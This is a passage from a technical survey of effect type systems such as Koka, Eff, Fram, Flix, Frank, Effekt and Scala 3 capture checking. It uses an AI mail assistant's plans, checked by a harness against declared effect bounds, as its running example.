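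On the second line, `each` receives the type `(list<a>, a -> b ! e2) -> list<b> ! e2` with fresh variables. The argument `messages` makes `a` equal to `text`. The callback `summarise` has the opened type `text -> text ! {infer | e3}`, so `b` is also `text` and `e2` is `{infer | e3}`. The whole call therefore has this row, which must equal the plan's row. Unifying `{mail_read | e1}` with `{infer | e3}` turns `e1` into `{infer | e4}` and `e3` into `{mail_read | e4}`, which makes the plan's row `{mail_read, infer | e4}`.

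As a result, the checker treats `summarise` as a function that may also read mail, but only for this use. The type of `summarise` itself is unchanged, and the plan's row gains no new effects because it already included `mail_read`.

On the third line, `join` has no effects, so its opened row is just a fresh variable, which becomes equal to the plan's row. `write_file` has the row `{file_write | e6}`. To unify this with `{mail_read, infer | e4}`, the algorithm first searches for `mail_read`, which makes `e6` equal to `{mail_read | e7}`. Then it searches for `infer`, which makes `e7` equal to `{infer | e8}`. Finally `e4` becomes `{file_write | e8}`. The plan's row has grown like this:

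```
after list_mail     {mail_read | e1}
after each          {mail_read, infer | e4}
after write_file    {mail_read, infer, file_write | e8}
```

Nothing else in the plan's type mentions `e8`, so Koka closes the row and reports

`save_digest : () -> () ! {mail_read, infer, file_write}`

If the plan had called `list_mail` twice, the second call would have had a row such as `{mail_read | e9}`. The search would find `mail_read` immediately, remove it from both rows and unify the tails, so the label would still occur only once.

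The same procedure can compare a plan with a declared bound if the bound is written as a closed row. Before it is closed, the row of `save_digest` ends in `e8`. With the bound `{mail_read, infer, file_write, net}`, the checker sets `e8` to `{net}` and accepts the plan. With `{mail_read, infer}`, it looks for `file_write`, reaches `{}` and fails. Leijen used closed rows in this way to split a web application between server and browser. The browser's part has the closed row `<dom, div>`, which allows access to the page and possible non-termination, so calling a function that writes a log file on the server is a type error, even if the call is inside a library.

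Leijen proved that the inference algorithm finds a principal type for every program that the typing rules accept. In a Markdown processor, one of Koka's largest early programs, nearly all functions had an empty inferred row, and only a handful at the top level had effects such as reading files. The 2016 report mentions programs of up to 14,000 lines. This evidence comes from the language's designer, but it suggests that equality between open rows loses little in ordinary code.

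### One variable per row

A tool with two callbacks has two unknown rows, and its own row has space for only one variable. Leijen's example is a function `foo(f, g)` that calls `f`, then `g`, and then throws an exception. The most direct type would use a union:

`foo : ∀ e1 e2. (() -> () ! e1, () -> () ! e2) -> () ! (e1 ∪ e2 ∪ {exn})`

The trouble is that inference then meets equations such as `e1 ∪ e2 = e3 ∪ e4`, which have no single most general solution, and the equations themselves have to become part of the types. Tate and Leijen's earlier version of Koka used subtyping constraints instead: `e1`, `e2` and `{exn}` must each fit within a third row. Leijen found that these constraints often became complex. Koka now infers

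`foo : ∀ e. (() -> () ! {exn | e}, () -> () ! {exn | e}) -> () ! {exn | e}`

Both callbacks have the same row as `foo`, but a row permits effects without requiring them, so `f` and `g` can have different effects and don't have to throw exceptions. If a plan passes in a function that reads mail and another that queries a model, the checker opens both rows and merges them. The call then has the row `{exn, mail_read, infer}`, which lists only effects that the call can perform.

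Koka's standard library contains such types. Koka's *std/core/hnd* module has a function `finally`, which takes a clean-up function and an action:

`finally : ∀ a e. (() -> () ! e, () -> a ! e) -> a ! e`

For the same reason, Koka would infer a type for `confirm_each` that differs from the one in the previous section. The body asks the user and calls the callback, so the callback's row would be `{ask | e}` instead of `e`. A call with a named callback such as `invite` has the same row under either type.

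The restriction applies to each row separately, so a type can still have several row variables. A tool that runs `f` and returns `g` without running it can keep `e1` for its own row and `e2` for the row of the returned function. But if the tool runs both and also returns `g`, its own row would need both variables, so Koka makes them equal, and the returned function's row then includes the labels of `f` as well.

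### What a missing label guarantees

Leijen's soundness theorem guarantees that a complete program with type `t` and row `r` either runs forever or ends in an answer with the same type and row. An answer may be an ordinary value or an uncaught exception.

Leijen uses this to prove that a program never ends in an uncaught exception if `exn` is not in its row `r`. Each step of a run preserves the type and the row, so if a run ended in an uncaught exception, that exception would also have the row `r`. The rule for throwing gives every exception a row that contains `exn`, so `r` would have to contain `exn`.

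The guarantee covers only effects that escape the program. In the 2016 report, `safediv` divides two numbers and raises an exception if the second is zero, so it has the label `exc`, the report's name for exceptions. `zerodiv` calls `safediv` inside a `catch` that returns 0. An exception may occur while `zerodiv` runs, but it never reaches the caller, so the row for `zerodiv` is empty.

Effects on memory can disappear in a similar way. Leijen gives a function that computes Fibonacci numbers with two mutable variables. Nothing outside the function can reach those variables. The checker can verify this because the name of the memory region occurs only in the effect, not in the types of the arguments or the result. Koka then removes the effect label automatically and gives the function an empty row.

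A stronger theorem holds for `div`, the label for possible non-termination. A program without `div` in its row always terminates. Programs can loop without visible recursion when a memory cell holds a function that calls the cell's contents, so Leijen's formal system adds `div` to every read from memory. Koka's compiler was meant to add it only where the cell could hold such a function, but this was not fully implemented in 2014. In the current *std/core/types*, the read operation takes this more exact condition as a hidden parameter, which the compiler fills in.

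In the 2014 design, all effects were built into the language, and a language designer wouldn't build in an effect like `mail_send`. The 2016 report added effects that developers can declare themselves, without changing the core of the inference algorithm. Leijen proved that if an expression is about to perform an operation of such an effect and no handler inside the expression covers it, the expression's row contains the operation's label. So if `send_mail` is an operation of the `mail_send` effect, a plan whose row lacks `mail_send` can't reach an unhandled `send_mail`.

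Hillerström and Lindley prove for Links that when a well-typed program stops, it has either returned a value or reached an operation that is in its effect row and that nothing inside the program handles. If the row is empty, a program that stops must have returned a value.

These proofs cover small core languages. According to Leijen's page for the 2014 paper, an earlier version contained a wrong lemma and mistakes in several proofs, which the updated article corrects. The full language also lets code bypass its effect types. The Koka library index lists a module of unsafe primitives for dismissing effects and another for dismissing divergence. A harness that ran Koka plans written by a model would have to forbid both modules, just as ELBA restricts its model to Safe Haskell.

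Koka's row system has hardly changed since 2014. `std/core/types` still builds rows from the empty row and an operation that adds one label at a time. It now separates effects that need a handler, including all those that developers declare, from `div` and the memory effects, which the system manages itself. The notes for the latest release, v3.2.3, contain only installation instructions.

### The argument for row polymorphism

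Hillerström and Lindley argue that row polymorphism is exactly the abstraction that extensible effects need. Effects are extensible if a developer can add a new one without rewriting the code that deals with the old ones.

They first argue that a handler for one effect should also work on programs with other effects, and pass those effects on. The handler's type therefore needs a row variable that stands for the remaining effects in both the input and output programs. In their game, the handler for `Move` takes a program with the row `{Move | e2}` and returns one with the row `{Move- | e2}`, where `e2` is the row variable.

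Unification then lets programmers combine handlers written without knowledge of each other's effects. A second handler, `report`, handles `Cheat` and returns a program with the row `{Cheat{p} | e1}`. When its result is passed to the handler for `Move`, the checker unifies `{Cheat{p} | e1}` with `{Move | e2}` and gets `{Move, Cheat{p} | e3}`. After the handler for `Move`, the row is `{Move-, Cheat{p} | e3}`. The function that runs the game accepts only the empty row, so `p` becomes absent and `e3` becomes empty.

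Several Haskell libraries offered handlers before Links did, and Hillerström and Lindley find that each encodes a restricted form of row polymorphism with other features of Haskell's types. These encodings are awkward because most of those features are ordered and rows are not. A developer who combines handlers from different sources may have to keep the effects in the same order everywhere. One proposal sorts the effects inside the type checker, but the checker can't always determine that two types are equal if they contain effect variables. Links already had row types for records and needed only a small extension.

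This shows that rows suit the task and that substitutes for them in Haskell are awkward, but it doesn't rule out other abstractions. Hillerström and Lindley also use the term "row polymorphism" broadly enough to include the language Frank, although its programmers never write an effect variable.

Subtyping accepts a function with few effects wherever the type permits more. Subtyping alone can't type `map` or `each` precisely, because it gives the callback's effects no name that the result's type could reuse. Opening a row gives much of the same flexibility as subtyping, but only for the function being mentioned. If a plan has a list of callbacks whose rows are all closed at `{infer}`, and a tool expects a list of callbacks with the row `{infer, net}`, subtyping accepts the list but row typing rejects it. Links requires the programmer to write an explicit conversion in such cases. Hillerström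 and Lindley say programmers seem to need one rarely, but describe the evidence for this as anecdotal.

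## Effect sets and subtyping in Eff, Fram and Flix

Koka rejects a plan that returns either `after_mail(f)` or `after_model(f)`. Eff and Fram, two research languages with effect handlers, can accept it because they treat effects as sets. Their checkers need only one set that contains the effects of both branches, so the two branches can have different effects.

### When one function may replace another

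Order and repetition don't matter in a set, so `{infer, infer}` is the same as `{infer}`. One effect set is a subeffect of another if the other contains it. Balik, Jędras and Polesiuk (2025), in *Deciding not to Decide*, define this relation for Fram with a few rules:

- `{} ⊆ A` and `A ⊆ A` for every effect set `A`.
- If `A ⊆ B` and `B ⊆ C`, then `A ⊆ C`.
- `A ⊆ A ∪ B` and `B ⊆ A ∪ B`.
- If `A ⊆ C` and `B ⊆ C`, then `A ∪ B ⊆ C`.

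A checker may treat an expression with the effects `A` as if it had the effects `B` whenever `A ⊆ B`. For functions this gives a subtyping rule, in which `<:` means "may replace":

```
(s -> t ! A)  <:  (s' -> t' ! B)
    if  s' <: s   and   t <: t'   and   A ⊆ B
```

By this rule, `summarise`, which has the effect set `{infer}`, can be passed to a tool that expects a callback of type `text -> text ! {infer, net}`.

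The condition on the arguments runs in the opposite direction from the other two. To see why, suppose a developer restricts the plan `for_each_message` to callbacks that only query a model:

`for_each_message : (text -> text ! {infer}) -> list<text> ! {mail_read, infer}`

Suppose also that the harness has a function `research(p)`, which passes the plan `p` a callback that looks things up on the web. It expects

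`p : (text -> text ! {infer, net}) -> list<text> ! {mail_read, infer, net}`

`research` can't use `for_each_message` as `p`, even though it has fewer effects than `p` may have. The callback type in `p` would have to be a subtype of the callback type in `for_each_message`, and `{infer, net} ⊆ {infer}` is false. Allowing this would be unsafe because `for_each_message` could pass its callback to code whose type lists only `infer`, and that code would then fetch web pages. The opposite replacement is safe as far as the callback is concerned, since a plan that accepts callbacks with `{infer, net}` also accepts those with only `{infer}`.

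Mutable containers don't allow replacement in either direction. If they did, one part of a plan could add `invite` to a queue whose type elsewhere in the plan lists only `infer`. Koka prevents the same leak by not adding a ∀ to the type of a new queue.

### Inference by collecting inclusions

Talpin and Jouvelot's inference algorithm creates a variable for each unknown effect, as Koka's does, but it collects inclusions between effects where Koka solves equations between rows. For `save_digest`, the checker would record:

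```
list_mail()                  {mail_read}
each(messages, summarise)    e,  where {infer} ⊆ e
join(summaries)              {}
write_file(...)              {file_write}
```

The subtyping rule produces the inclusion because `summarise` must fit the callback parameter of `each`. The plan's effect set is `{mail_read, file_write} ∪ e`, and the smallest solution, `e = {infer}`, gives the same three labels as in Koka. Here `summarise` keeps the effect set `{infer}` throughout, whereas Koka's checker had to treat it temporarily as a function that might also read mail.

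The smallest solution is the right one for a plan without parameters. But if the unknown effect belongs to a callback parameter, a smaller set makes the plan accept fewer callbacks, so the checker shouldn't choose a solution yet. In 1991, Jouvelot and Gifford proposed storing the unsolved constraints in the function's type, in the form `∀ e. [constraints] type`. Whoever uses the function chooses `e` and has to satisfy the constraints. Talpin and Jouvelot also stored constraints in the type, in their case inclusions. Jouvelot and Gifford had claimed that their algorithm was sound and complete, but Balik and colleagues report that a subtle mistake about bound variables made the theorems false, with no apparent simple fix.

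### Eff's casts

Karachalias, Pretnar and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Effect Subtyping*, use types of this form for Eff. Even a function that does nothing but run an action gets two inclusions:

`run : ∀ a a' e e'. [a <: a', e ⊆ e'] (() -> a ! e) -> a' ! e'`

Koka's type for `run` would be `∀ a e. (() -> a ! e) -> a ! e`. In a language with subtyping, that type is just as general, because a caller can later enlarge the effects of the result. This example shows why Leijen found constraints hard to work with, and why such systems need a way to simplify them.

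Eff's compiler also writes the inclusions into the program. Wherever an expression's typing depends on one, the compiler inserts a cast with a coercion, a term that proves the inclusion. In a plan that calls `list_mail` and then `summarise`, one cast carries a proof of `{mail_read} ⊆ {mail_read, infer}` and the other a proof of `{infer} ⊆ {mail_read, infer}`. An earlier optimising compiler for Eff left the types of its core language implicit, which made its program transformations fragile. With explicit casts, a faulty transformation soon produces a type error.

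Karachalias and colleagues ruled out rows because unification can force a pure computation to take on the effects of its surroundings, and the compiler then misses a chance to optimise it. Their inference algorithm finds principal types. They checked most of their results, though not the theorems about inference, with the Abella proof assistant. The checked results include a proof that a compiler can erase all the casts without changing what a program does.

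### Fram's two stages

Subeffecting changes the effect labels in a type but never its shape, so a function from text to text remains one whatever its effects. Fram therefore infers types in two stages. The first ignores effects and determines the ordinary types. The second starts from those types and creates a variable for each effect the programmer left out. Since every function arrow is already in place, comparing two types in this stage can only produce constraints on effects.

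As in Eff, the types may carry inclusions, and sometimes these make a type more precise. Here is an example from Balik and colleagues, adapted to the mail assistant. Suppose `enqueue` stores a job for later and accepts any job whose effects are within `{mail_send}`:

`enqueue : (() -> () ! {mail_send}) -> () ! {}`

```
now_or_later(now, f):
  if now: f()
  else:   enqueue(f)
```

Without inclusions, the type of `now_or_later` would have to give both the callback and the function itself the effect `mail_send`, even when the callback is pure. Fram can give it the type

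`now_or_later : ∀ e. [e ⊆ {mail_send}] (bool, () -> () ! e) -> () ! e`

A call whose callback is pure now has no effects, one whose callback sends mail has the effect set `{mail_send}`, and the checker rejects a callback that fetches a page.

Fram allows a type to carry only upper bounds on its own variables, like the one on `e`. If a type could carry any inclusion, it could carry `{mail_send} ⊆ {}`, which is never true. The author of a faulty tool would then miss the error, which would appear later in somebody else's plan. Upper bounds can't contradict each other, since setting every variable to the empty set satisfies them all.

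### Callbacks that are themselves polymorphic

Some tools need a callback that is effect-polymorphic itself, so that a ∀ stands inside the type of a parameter. This is called higher-rank polymorphism. A tool that opens a file for the duration of a callback, much like the directory function in the Scala tool server, could have the type

`with_file : ∀ e. (path, ∀ h. file<h> -> () ! (h ∪ e)) -> () ! ({file_read, file_write} ∪ e)`

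Every operation on a `file<h>` has the effect `h`. The callback must work for every `h`, so no code outside it is allowed the effect `h`. This prevents the callback from passing the file object out for use after the file is closed. A Koka row can contain only one variable, so it can't express `h ∪ e` directly. A language designer could make `h` a variable for a single label, but then unification would not always have a most general solution.

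Higher-rank types make inference harder. Balik and colleagues show this with a function `g`, which uses a known function `f`:

```
f : (int -> int ! {io}) -> int ! {db}

g(h : ∀ x. int -> int ! _) = h(f(h))
```

The label `io` stands for input and output, and `db` stands for database access. The underscore is a wildcard for an effect that the programmer leaves for the checker to infer. `g` passes `h` to `f` and then calls `h` on the result.

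Suppose the checker fills the wildcard with `x`. It may then replace `x` with `{}` each time the body mentions `h`. Passing `h` to `f` is allowed because `{} ⊆ {io}`, and the final call of `h` adds no effect:

`g : (∀ x. int -> int ! x) -> int ! {db}`

If the checker fills the wildcard with `{io}` instead, `f` still accepts `h`, but the final call adds `io`:

`g : (∀ x. int -> int ! {io}) -> int ! {io, db}`

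A callback that satisfies `int -> int ! x` for every `x` must satisfy it when `x` is empty, so the type ending in `{db}` allows only pure callbacks. The type ending in `{io, db}` also allows callbacks that perform `io`, but it lists `io` even when the callback is pure.

Under the subtyping rule, neither type can replace the other. Because the rule reverses the condition on arguments, replacing the `{io, db}` type with the `{db}` type would require `{io} ⊆ x` for every `x`. The opposite replacement would require `{io, db} ⊆ {db}`. Both conditions are false, and Balik and colleagues conclude that `g` has no principal type.

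This is awkward for a checker that must report a single bound for a higher-order plan. If it reports `{db}`, the report is true only for pure callbacks, and the harness has to enforce that condition. If it reports `{io, db}`, a user who forbids `io` can't run the plan, even with a pure callback. Besides the plan itself, the checker needs either the declared bound or the callbacks the plan will receive. Its report has to state what it assumes about the callback along with the labels.

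For this `g`, the developer can escape the choice by deleting `∀ x.` from the annotation. The callback's effect then becomes an ordinary variable with an upper bound, and one type covers both cases:

`g : ∀ e. [e ⊆ {io}] (int -> int ! e) -> int ! ({db} ∪ e)`

That doesn't help with a tool like `with_file`, which relies on its inner quantifier to keep the file object from escaping.

### From inclusions to propositional logic

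Fram's algorithm postpones the decision about the wildcard. It creates a propositional variable `p`, which is either true or false, and writes the annotation on `h` as

`∀ x. int -> int ! (c ∪ x?p)`

Here `x?p` means `x` if `p` is true and `{}` if it is false, and `c` stands for any effects other than `x`. If `p` is true and `c` is empty, `g` gets the type ending in `{db}`. If `p` is false and `c = {io}`, `g` gets the type ending in `{io, db}`.

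The checker may later collect an inclusion that mentions `x`. Because `x` has no meaning outside its quantifier, the checker translates the part of the inclusion that involves `x` into a logical formula before leaving the quantifier's scope. For example, `x?p ⊆ x?q` holds for every `x` exactly when `p` implies `q`, so the checker keeps the formula `p ⇒ q`. It then replaces `x` with `{}` in the inclusion.

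At the end of the program, the checker does the same for every remaining label. For each inclusion `A ⊆ B` and each label, it adds the formula "if the label is in `A`, it is in `B`". This leaves one formula of propositional logic. A SAT solver then searches for true and false values that satisfy the formula. If it shows that there are none, the program has a type error.

Balik and colleagues proved that this algorithm is sound and complete relative to the typing rules, and checked both proofs with the Rocq proof assistant, the successor to Coq. Soundness here means that every solution of the formula gives a typing that the rules allow, and completeness means that every typing that the rules allow is an instance of the algorithm's result. The paper leaves to standard methods the proof that the rules themselves are sound, meaning that no run performs an effect missing from the type.

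They also proved that inference would still be decidable if types couldn't carry inclusions at all. But their algorithm for that case creates up to 2^n variables for a definition whose type has n arrows, which they consider impractical.

Deciding whether a propositional formula can be satisfied is NP-complete, so it can take a very long time in the worst case. Balik and colleagues found the formulas from Fram programs easy to solve, and wrote their own solver for them. In Fram's interactive mode, a programmer enters one definition at a time, so a function like `g` can be defined before any code uses it. After every input, the interpreter checks that the formula still has a solution, but it fixes the value of a variable only when no other value is possible. Similarly, if a harness received a plan from an agent in pieces, the effects of `g` could remain open until a later piece used it.

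### Boolean effects in Flix

Flix, a language from Aarhus University and collaborators, supports intersection and complement of effects as well as union. An effect in Flix is a formula over labels and variables, and `A − B` is short for the intersection of `A` with the complement of `B`. Like Koka's checker, Flix's solves equations, but in Flix they are between formulas.

The extra operations solve the problem that led Koka to allow repeated labels, which is that `{exn} ∪ e = {exn}` has two solutions, `{}` and `{exn}`. With intersection, `e = {exn} ∩ e'` covers both, where `e'` can be anything. *Qualified Types with Boolean Algebras* (Lee, Starup and colleagues, 2025) explains that any Boolean equation with a solution has a most general one. Flix can therefore give a tool with two callbacks the effects `e1 ∪ e2`, whereas Koka has to make the two callbacks share a variable.

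One method for finding the most general solution is successive variable elimination:

1. Rewrite the equation `A = B` as `D = {}`, where `D` contains the labels that are in exactly one of `A` and `B`.
2. Choose a variable `e`. Let `D0` be `D` with `e` replaced by the empty set, and `D1` be `D` with `e` replaced by the set of all labels.
3. A solution for `e` must contain everything in `D0` and nothing in `D1`. Set `e = D0 ∪ (e' − D1)`, where `e'` is fresh.
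4. Such a set exists only if `D0 ∩ D1 = {}`. This equation has one variable fewer, so solve it in the same way. Once no variables are left, the equation is simply true or false.

For `{exn} ∪ e = {exn}`, `D` is `e − {exn}`. Then `D0` is empty and `D1` is every label except `exn`, so `e = e' ∩ {exn}`, as above. Each round uses two copies of `D`, so the formulas can grow exponentially.

### Excluding an effect

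Lutze, Madsen and colleagues (2023), in *With or Without You*, use complements to type functions that accept any callback except one with certain effects. A good candidate in the mail assistant is `retry`, which can send the same email twice. A safer version would be

`retry_no_mail : ∀ a e. (int, () -> a ! (e − {mail_send})) -> a ! (e − {mail_send})`

A callback that fetches a page gives the equation `{net} = e − {mail_send}`. The solutions for `e` are `{net}` and `{net, mail_send}`, and with either one the call has the effect set `{net}`. A callback that sends mail gives `{mail_send} = e − {mail_send}`, which has no solution, so the checker rejects the callback. As with `each_no_mail` in Links, the type would also allow any label added later.

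Lee and colleagues give the example of a scheduler that stores functions and runs them later. Its type excludes the effect `Block`, because one function that waits for input would hold up all the others. If a program schedules a function that reads a line from the console, the compiler reports a type error. They also list other uses, such as preventing an error handler from throwing exceptions or an iterator from modifying the collection it is going through.

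Lutze and colleagues proved that a program never performs an excluded effect. To find out whether programmers need types that exclude effects, they searched open-source projects and found 59 code fragments that are correct only if some effect is excluded. According to the artifact for *With or Without You*, each fragment had a comment that pointed to the restriction. They rewrote all 59 in Flix so that the compiler enforces the restriction. Programmers evidently rely on such restrictions and write them in comments for lack of a better means, though we can't tell from such a collection how common they are.

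### Subeffecting in Flix

For years Flix had effect sets without subeffecting, which caused surprising errors. In the scheduler example, one stored function prints the current user and has the effects `{Env, IO}`, and another prints the current hour and has the effects `{Time, IO}`. The checker inferred from the first function that the scheduler's list held functions with exactly the effects `{Env, IO}`, so it rejected the second.

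Lee and colleagues added subeffecting to Flix at the point where code creates a function. If the body has effects `P`, the function's type may have any effects `Q` with `P ⊆ Q`. The checker expresses this as the equation `P ∪ y = Q` with a fresh variable `y`, so it can keep using Boolean unification. Koka does something similar by opening a row, but it does this where code mentions a named function. A Flix function whose effects are already fixed, such as one stored in a list, still can't gain effects without an unchecked cast.

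To see whether this limited form is enough, they examined Flix's standard library of about 37,500 lines. Before the change, its programmers had inserted 47 explicit casts to enlarge an effect, mostly in code that builds up a chain of functions to avoid overflowing the stack. Applying the new rule to functions written inside other functions makes 46 of these casts unnecessary, and applying it to implementations of a shared interface removes the need for the last one.

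The same survey shows how much a library depends on effect polymorphism:

| Functions in Flix's standard library | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | 2,027 | 57% |
| Effect-polymorphic | 1,383 | 39% |
| Fixed, non-empty effects | 133 | 4% |
| Total | 3,543 | 100% |

An agent's tools would probably divide up differently from the standard library, which consists largely of data structures, which have no effects of their own. Most of an agent's basic tools exist for their effects. But the glue code in a plan, such as `each` and `join`, is much like the library.

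### The cost of inference, and Flix today

Boolean unification is NP-hard, so its speed in practice matters. *Fast and Efficient Boolean Unification for Hindley-Milner-Style Type and Effect Systems* (Madsen, van de Pol and Henriksen, 2023) describes how faster unification raised the Flix compiler's throughput from 8,580 to 15,917 lines per second. After this change, effects added 16% to type inference time and less than 7% to total compilation time.

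Lee and colleagues measured a later compiler, which processed about 101,500 lines of the standard library and its tests per second without subeffecting. Adding subeffecting to nested functions increased the number of effect variables by 9.4% and slowed the compiler by about 4%. Each of the other variants slowed it by 5% or less, but they didn't publish a figure for all the variants combined. At these speeds, inference for a plan of a few dozen lines would take hardly any time compared with a single query to a language model.

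Lee and colleagues also proved in Rocq that programs in their core calculus perform effects only where the types allow them. They relate Flix's own rules to that calculus by a translation that they describe as a sketch. Flix's current documentation lists subeffecting and effect exclusion as language features. It presents the effect system partly as a security measure, since a pure function from an untrusted library can't access the file system or the network.

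The documentation also describes purity reflection, which lets a library function check whether a callback is pure. A tool can then detect something about what `e` stands for, as it can with run-time inspection in Long and colleagues' language, so a test with a pure stub in place of `summarise` no longer shows how the tool will treat the real callback.

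## Tracking effects without effect variables: Frank, Effekt, Scala 3 and modal types

In Koka, Fram and Flix, a function's type includes its effects, so the type of a tool that accepts any callback needs an effect variable. One can also read an effect type as a permission that the surrounding code grants. If a plan may query a model, so may any callback that the plan defines inline and passes to `each`. The type of `each` then needs no effect variable, because the callback uses only permissions that the plan already has.

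Doing without effect variables could greatly simplify method signatures. In *Capturing Types*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Odersky and colleagues (2023) point out that nearly every method in an object-oriented language is higher-order, because the objects it receives have methods of their own, so nearly every method would need a quantifier over effects. They suspect this is the main reason programmers haven't adopted effect systems.

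### Frank's ambient ability

Frank is a research language built around this second reading. Lindley, McBride and McLaughlin (2016), in *Do Be Do Be Do*, use the term "ability" for the set of effects that a piece of code has permission to perform. The ability in force at a given point of the program is the ambient ability. In the notation of the mail assistant, Frank's type for `each` is

`each : (list<a>, a -> b) -> list<b>`

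An arrow without labels stands for the ambient ability here, so readers can easily mistake it for a pure function type. A programmer who wants a pure callback has to write the empty ability explicitly.

Unlike Koka, Frank doesn't infer effects. Its checker verifies that each call in a plan stays within the labels in the plan's signature. If the signature of `digest` leaves out `infer`, the checker rejects the line that passes `summarise` to `each`. A harness with a declared bound needs much the same check, and it could use the bound as the signature. But the checker won't report that a plan uses fewer effects than its signature allows, so under a bound of seven labels, it doesn't distinguish a plan that only reads mail from one that uses all seven.

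Frank expands the short type into the familiar one with the row variable `e`, using one hidden variable per signature. An early draft of the design banned explicit effect variables. Lindley and colleagues later allowed them because a data structure might hold several functions with different abilities, though they had not yet found a compelling use for them.

The hidden variables can also resurface in error messages. *Modal Effect Types* describes a function that yields every item of a list by passing `yield` to `map`. If the programmer forgets to declare `yield`, Frank reports that it cannot unify `e` with `yield, £`, though neither `e` nor `£` occurs in the program. That message would give little help to an agent that repairs its plans from type errors, as the model in ELBA does.

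### Effekt's second-class callbacks

In Effekt, code can perform an effect only if it holds a capability, which is a value in the program. For instance, a plan sends mail by calling a function `mail` that it has received, and code without access to `mail` can't send any. In *Effekt*, Brachthäuser, Schuster and Ostermann (2020) write that effect types express "which capabilities a computation requires from its context".

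The simplest higher-order function is `apply`, which takes a number and a function and calls the function on the number. Tang and Lindley give its type in System C, the core calculus of Effekt:

`apply : (int, f : int ⇒ ()) ⇒ ()`

No effects appear in the type. The callback `f` may use any capability that is in scope where the caller writes it, so `apply` works with every callback. This is usually called contextual effect polymorphism. The checker still tracks what a particular call can do by adding the actual callback's capabilities to those of the call.

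The double arrow marks a second-class function, which a program may call or pass as an argument but may not return or store. A capability is valid only inside the scope that created it. A second-class function can't carry a capability out of that scope, so its type doesn't have to list the capabilities it uses. *Scoped Capabilities for Polymorphic Effects* (2022) describes the approach as convenient and lightweight but restrictive, since it also forbids harmless returns in which the function would have stayed within the scope.

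Brachthäuser and colleagues concede that their design makes it harder to reason about purity. An empty effect set on a tool means only that the tool requires no additional effects from its caller. Its callback may still use any effect available to the caller.

In the mail assistant, `each`, `retry` and `or_else` fit this scheme because they don't use the callback after they return. `later` and `delay` don't fit because their callbacks outlive the call.

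### What a returned function holds

The same difficulty appears if one curries `apply`, so that it takes `f` first and returns a function that waits for the number. The three languages give it these types:

| Language | Type of the curried `apply` |
|---|---|
| Koka | `∀ e. (int -> () ! e) -> (int -> () ! e) ! {}` |
| Effekt | `(f : int ⇒ ()) ⇒ (int ⇒ () at {f})` |
| Scala 3 | `(f: Int => Unit): Int ->{f} Unit` |

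The `{f}` in the last two rows is a capture set, a list of the capabilities that a value may use. To return a function in Effekt, the programmer has to box it, which turns it into an ordinary value with a capture set in its type. If the callback passed to the curried `apply` uses `mail`, the checker replaces `f` with `mail`, and the result has the type `int ⇒ () at {mail}`. Here `f` serves the same purpose as Koka's `e`, but the programmer doesn't have to declare it separately because it is already the parameter's name.

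Scala 3 can attach a capture set to any type. As Scala's *Tracked Capabilities Overview* explains, `T^{c}` is the type of values of type `T` that can access the capability `c`. A function of type `A -> B` holds no capabilities, one of type `A ->{c} B` holds at most `c`, and one of type `A => B` may hold anything. The list function `map` keeps the signature it has always had in Scala:

`def map(f: A => B): List[B]`

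Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues call this polymorphism "for free", but explain that the type of a lazy result must include the function it will call later. `map` on a list has made all its calls to `f` by the time it returns, so the resulting list holds no capabilities. `map` on an iterator calls `f` only when the program requests the next item. In their example, a program maps a function that may throw an exception over an iterator, inside a block that catches the exception. The program requests the first item after the block has ended, so nothing catches the exception. A lazy version of `each` would therefore return `LazyList[B]^{f}`, and a plan could not read the list where the capabilities of `f` are no longer valid.

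Capture sets contain program values, while rows contain kinds of effect, so a capture set can distinguish two resources that have the same effect. If a plan has access to two mail accounts, a capture set can show that a callback uses `work_mail` and not `home_mail`, whereas the row is `{mail_send}` either way. One capability can also derive from another. In Scala's documentation, a logger `lg` writes to the file `out`, so the checker treats `{lg}` as smaller than `{out}`. A function that only writes to the log is therefore accepted where the bound is `{out}`.

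System C is less precise in another respect. To stay sound, it assumes that a function calls each of its callback parameters at least once, even if the function only boxes the callback and returns it. Passing a mail-sending callback to the curried `apply` therefore counts as using `mail`, although this step sends nothing. Koka gives the same step an empty row. System C's `mail` is a spurious label in the sense used for `digest`, and a bound that forbids mail would rule out the step.

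Capture checking in Scala is still experimental, though the documentation calls it "quite mature" and expects it to become stable soon.

### A folder handle that must not escape

Suppose a tool opens a folder, passes a handle to a callback, closes the folder and returns the callback's result. The callback should be able to use the handle freely, but no code should be able to use it after the folder is closed. The directory function in Odersky and colleagues' tool server for agents follows this pattern.

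The version with effect variables has a quantifier inside the callback's type, like `with_file` in Fram, which makes it a rank-2 type:

`with_folder : ∀ a e. (path, ∀ h. folder<h> -> a ! {use<h> | e}) -> a ! {file_read, file_write | e}`

The variable `h` stands for this particular opening of the folder, and every operation on a `folder<h>` has the label `use<h>`. Because `h` is only a parameter of a label here, a Koka row can still end in `e`. Koka has a feature of this kind, which *First-Class Names for Effect Handlers* (Xie, Cong and colleagues, 2022) calls scoped effects.

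Consider three callbacks, where `read_in` reads a file from an open folder:

```
d -> read_in(d, "june.txt")
d -> d
d -> (() -> read_in(d, "june.txt"))
```

The first returns text, so `a` is `text` and the checker accepts it. The second returns the handle, so `a` would have to be `folder<h>`. But the quantifier for `a` is outside the one for `h`, so `a` must be the same type for every `h` and can't contain `h`. The checker therefore rejects the second callback.

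The third is harder to catch because the handle is inside the function it returns. That function's type, `() -> text ! {use<h>}`, mentions `h`, so the checker rejects it too. This is why `h` has to occur in the effect as well as in the type of the handle. If reading from the folder had only the label `file_read`, the returned function would have the type `() -> text ! {file_read}`, which wouldn't show that the function depends on a closed folder.

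The Scala version follows the pattern of an example in the documentation that lends out a logger:

```
def withFolder[T](path: String)(op: Folder^ => T): T =
  val folder = new Folder(path)
  val result = op(folder)
  folder.close()
  result
```

The first callback again returns plain text. The third returns a function of type `() ->{d} String`, where `d` is the callback's own parameter. The result type `T` must be valid outside the callback, where `d` doesn't exist, so the checker rejects the program. For a similar example with an output file `f`, Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues report an error message that the result leaks `f`.

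Both versions rely on the rule that a name may not occur in a type outside the name's scope. The rank-2 type has to introduce a new name and add it to the handle's type and to a label, while Scala reuses the name of a parameter. In Effekt without boxes, the handle is second-class and can't leave in any form, so its type doesn't have to prevent that. All of these checks still allow the callback to return the contents of `june.txt`.

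### Modal effect types

Effekt and Scala need a capture set when a function returns another function that holds a capability. *Modal Effect Types* proposes a system, Met, in which a returned function usually needs no annotation. Its designers want to add effect tracking to existing languages such as OCaml without rewriting the type signatures of old libraries.

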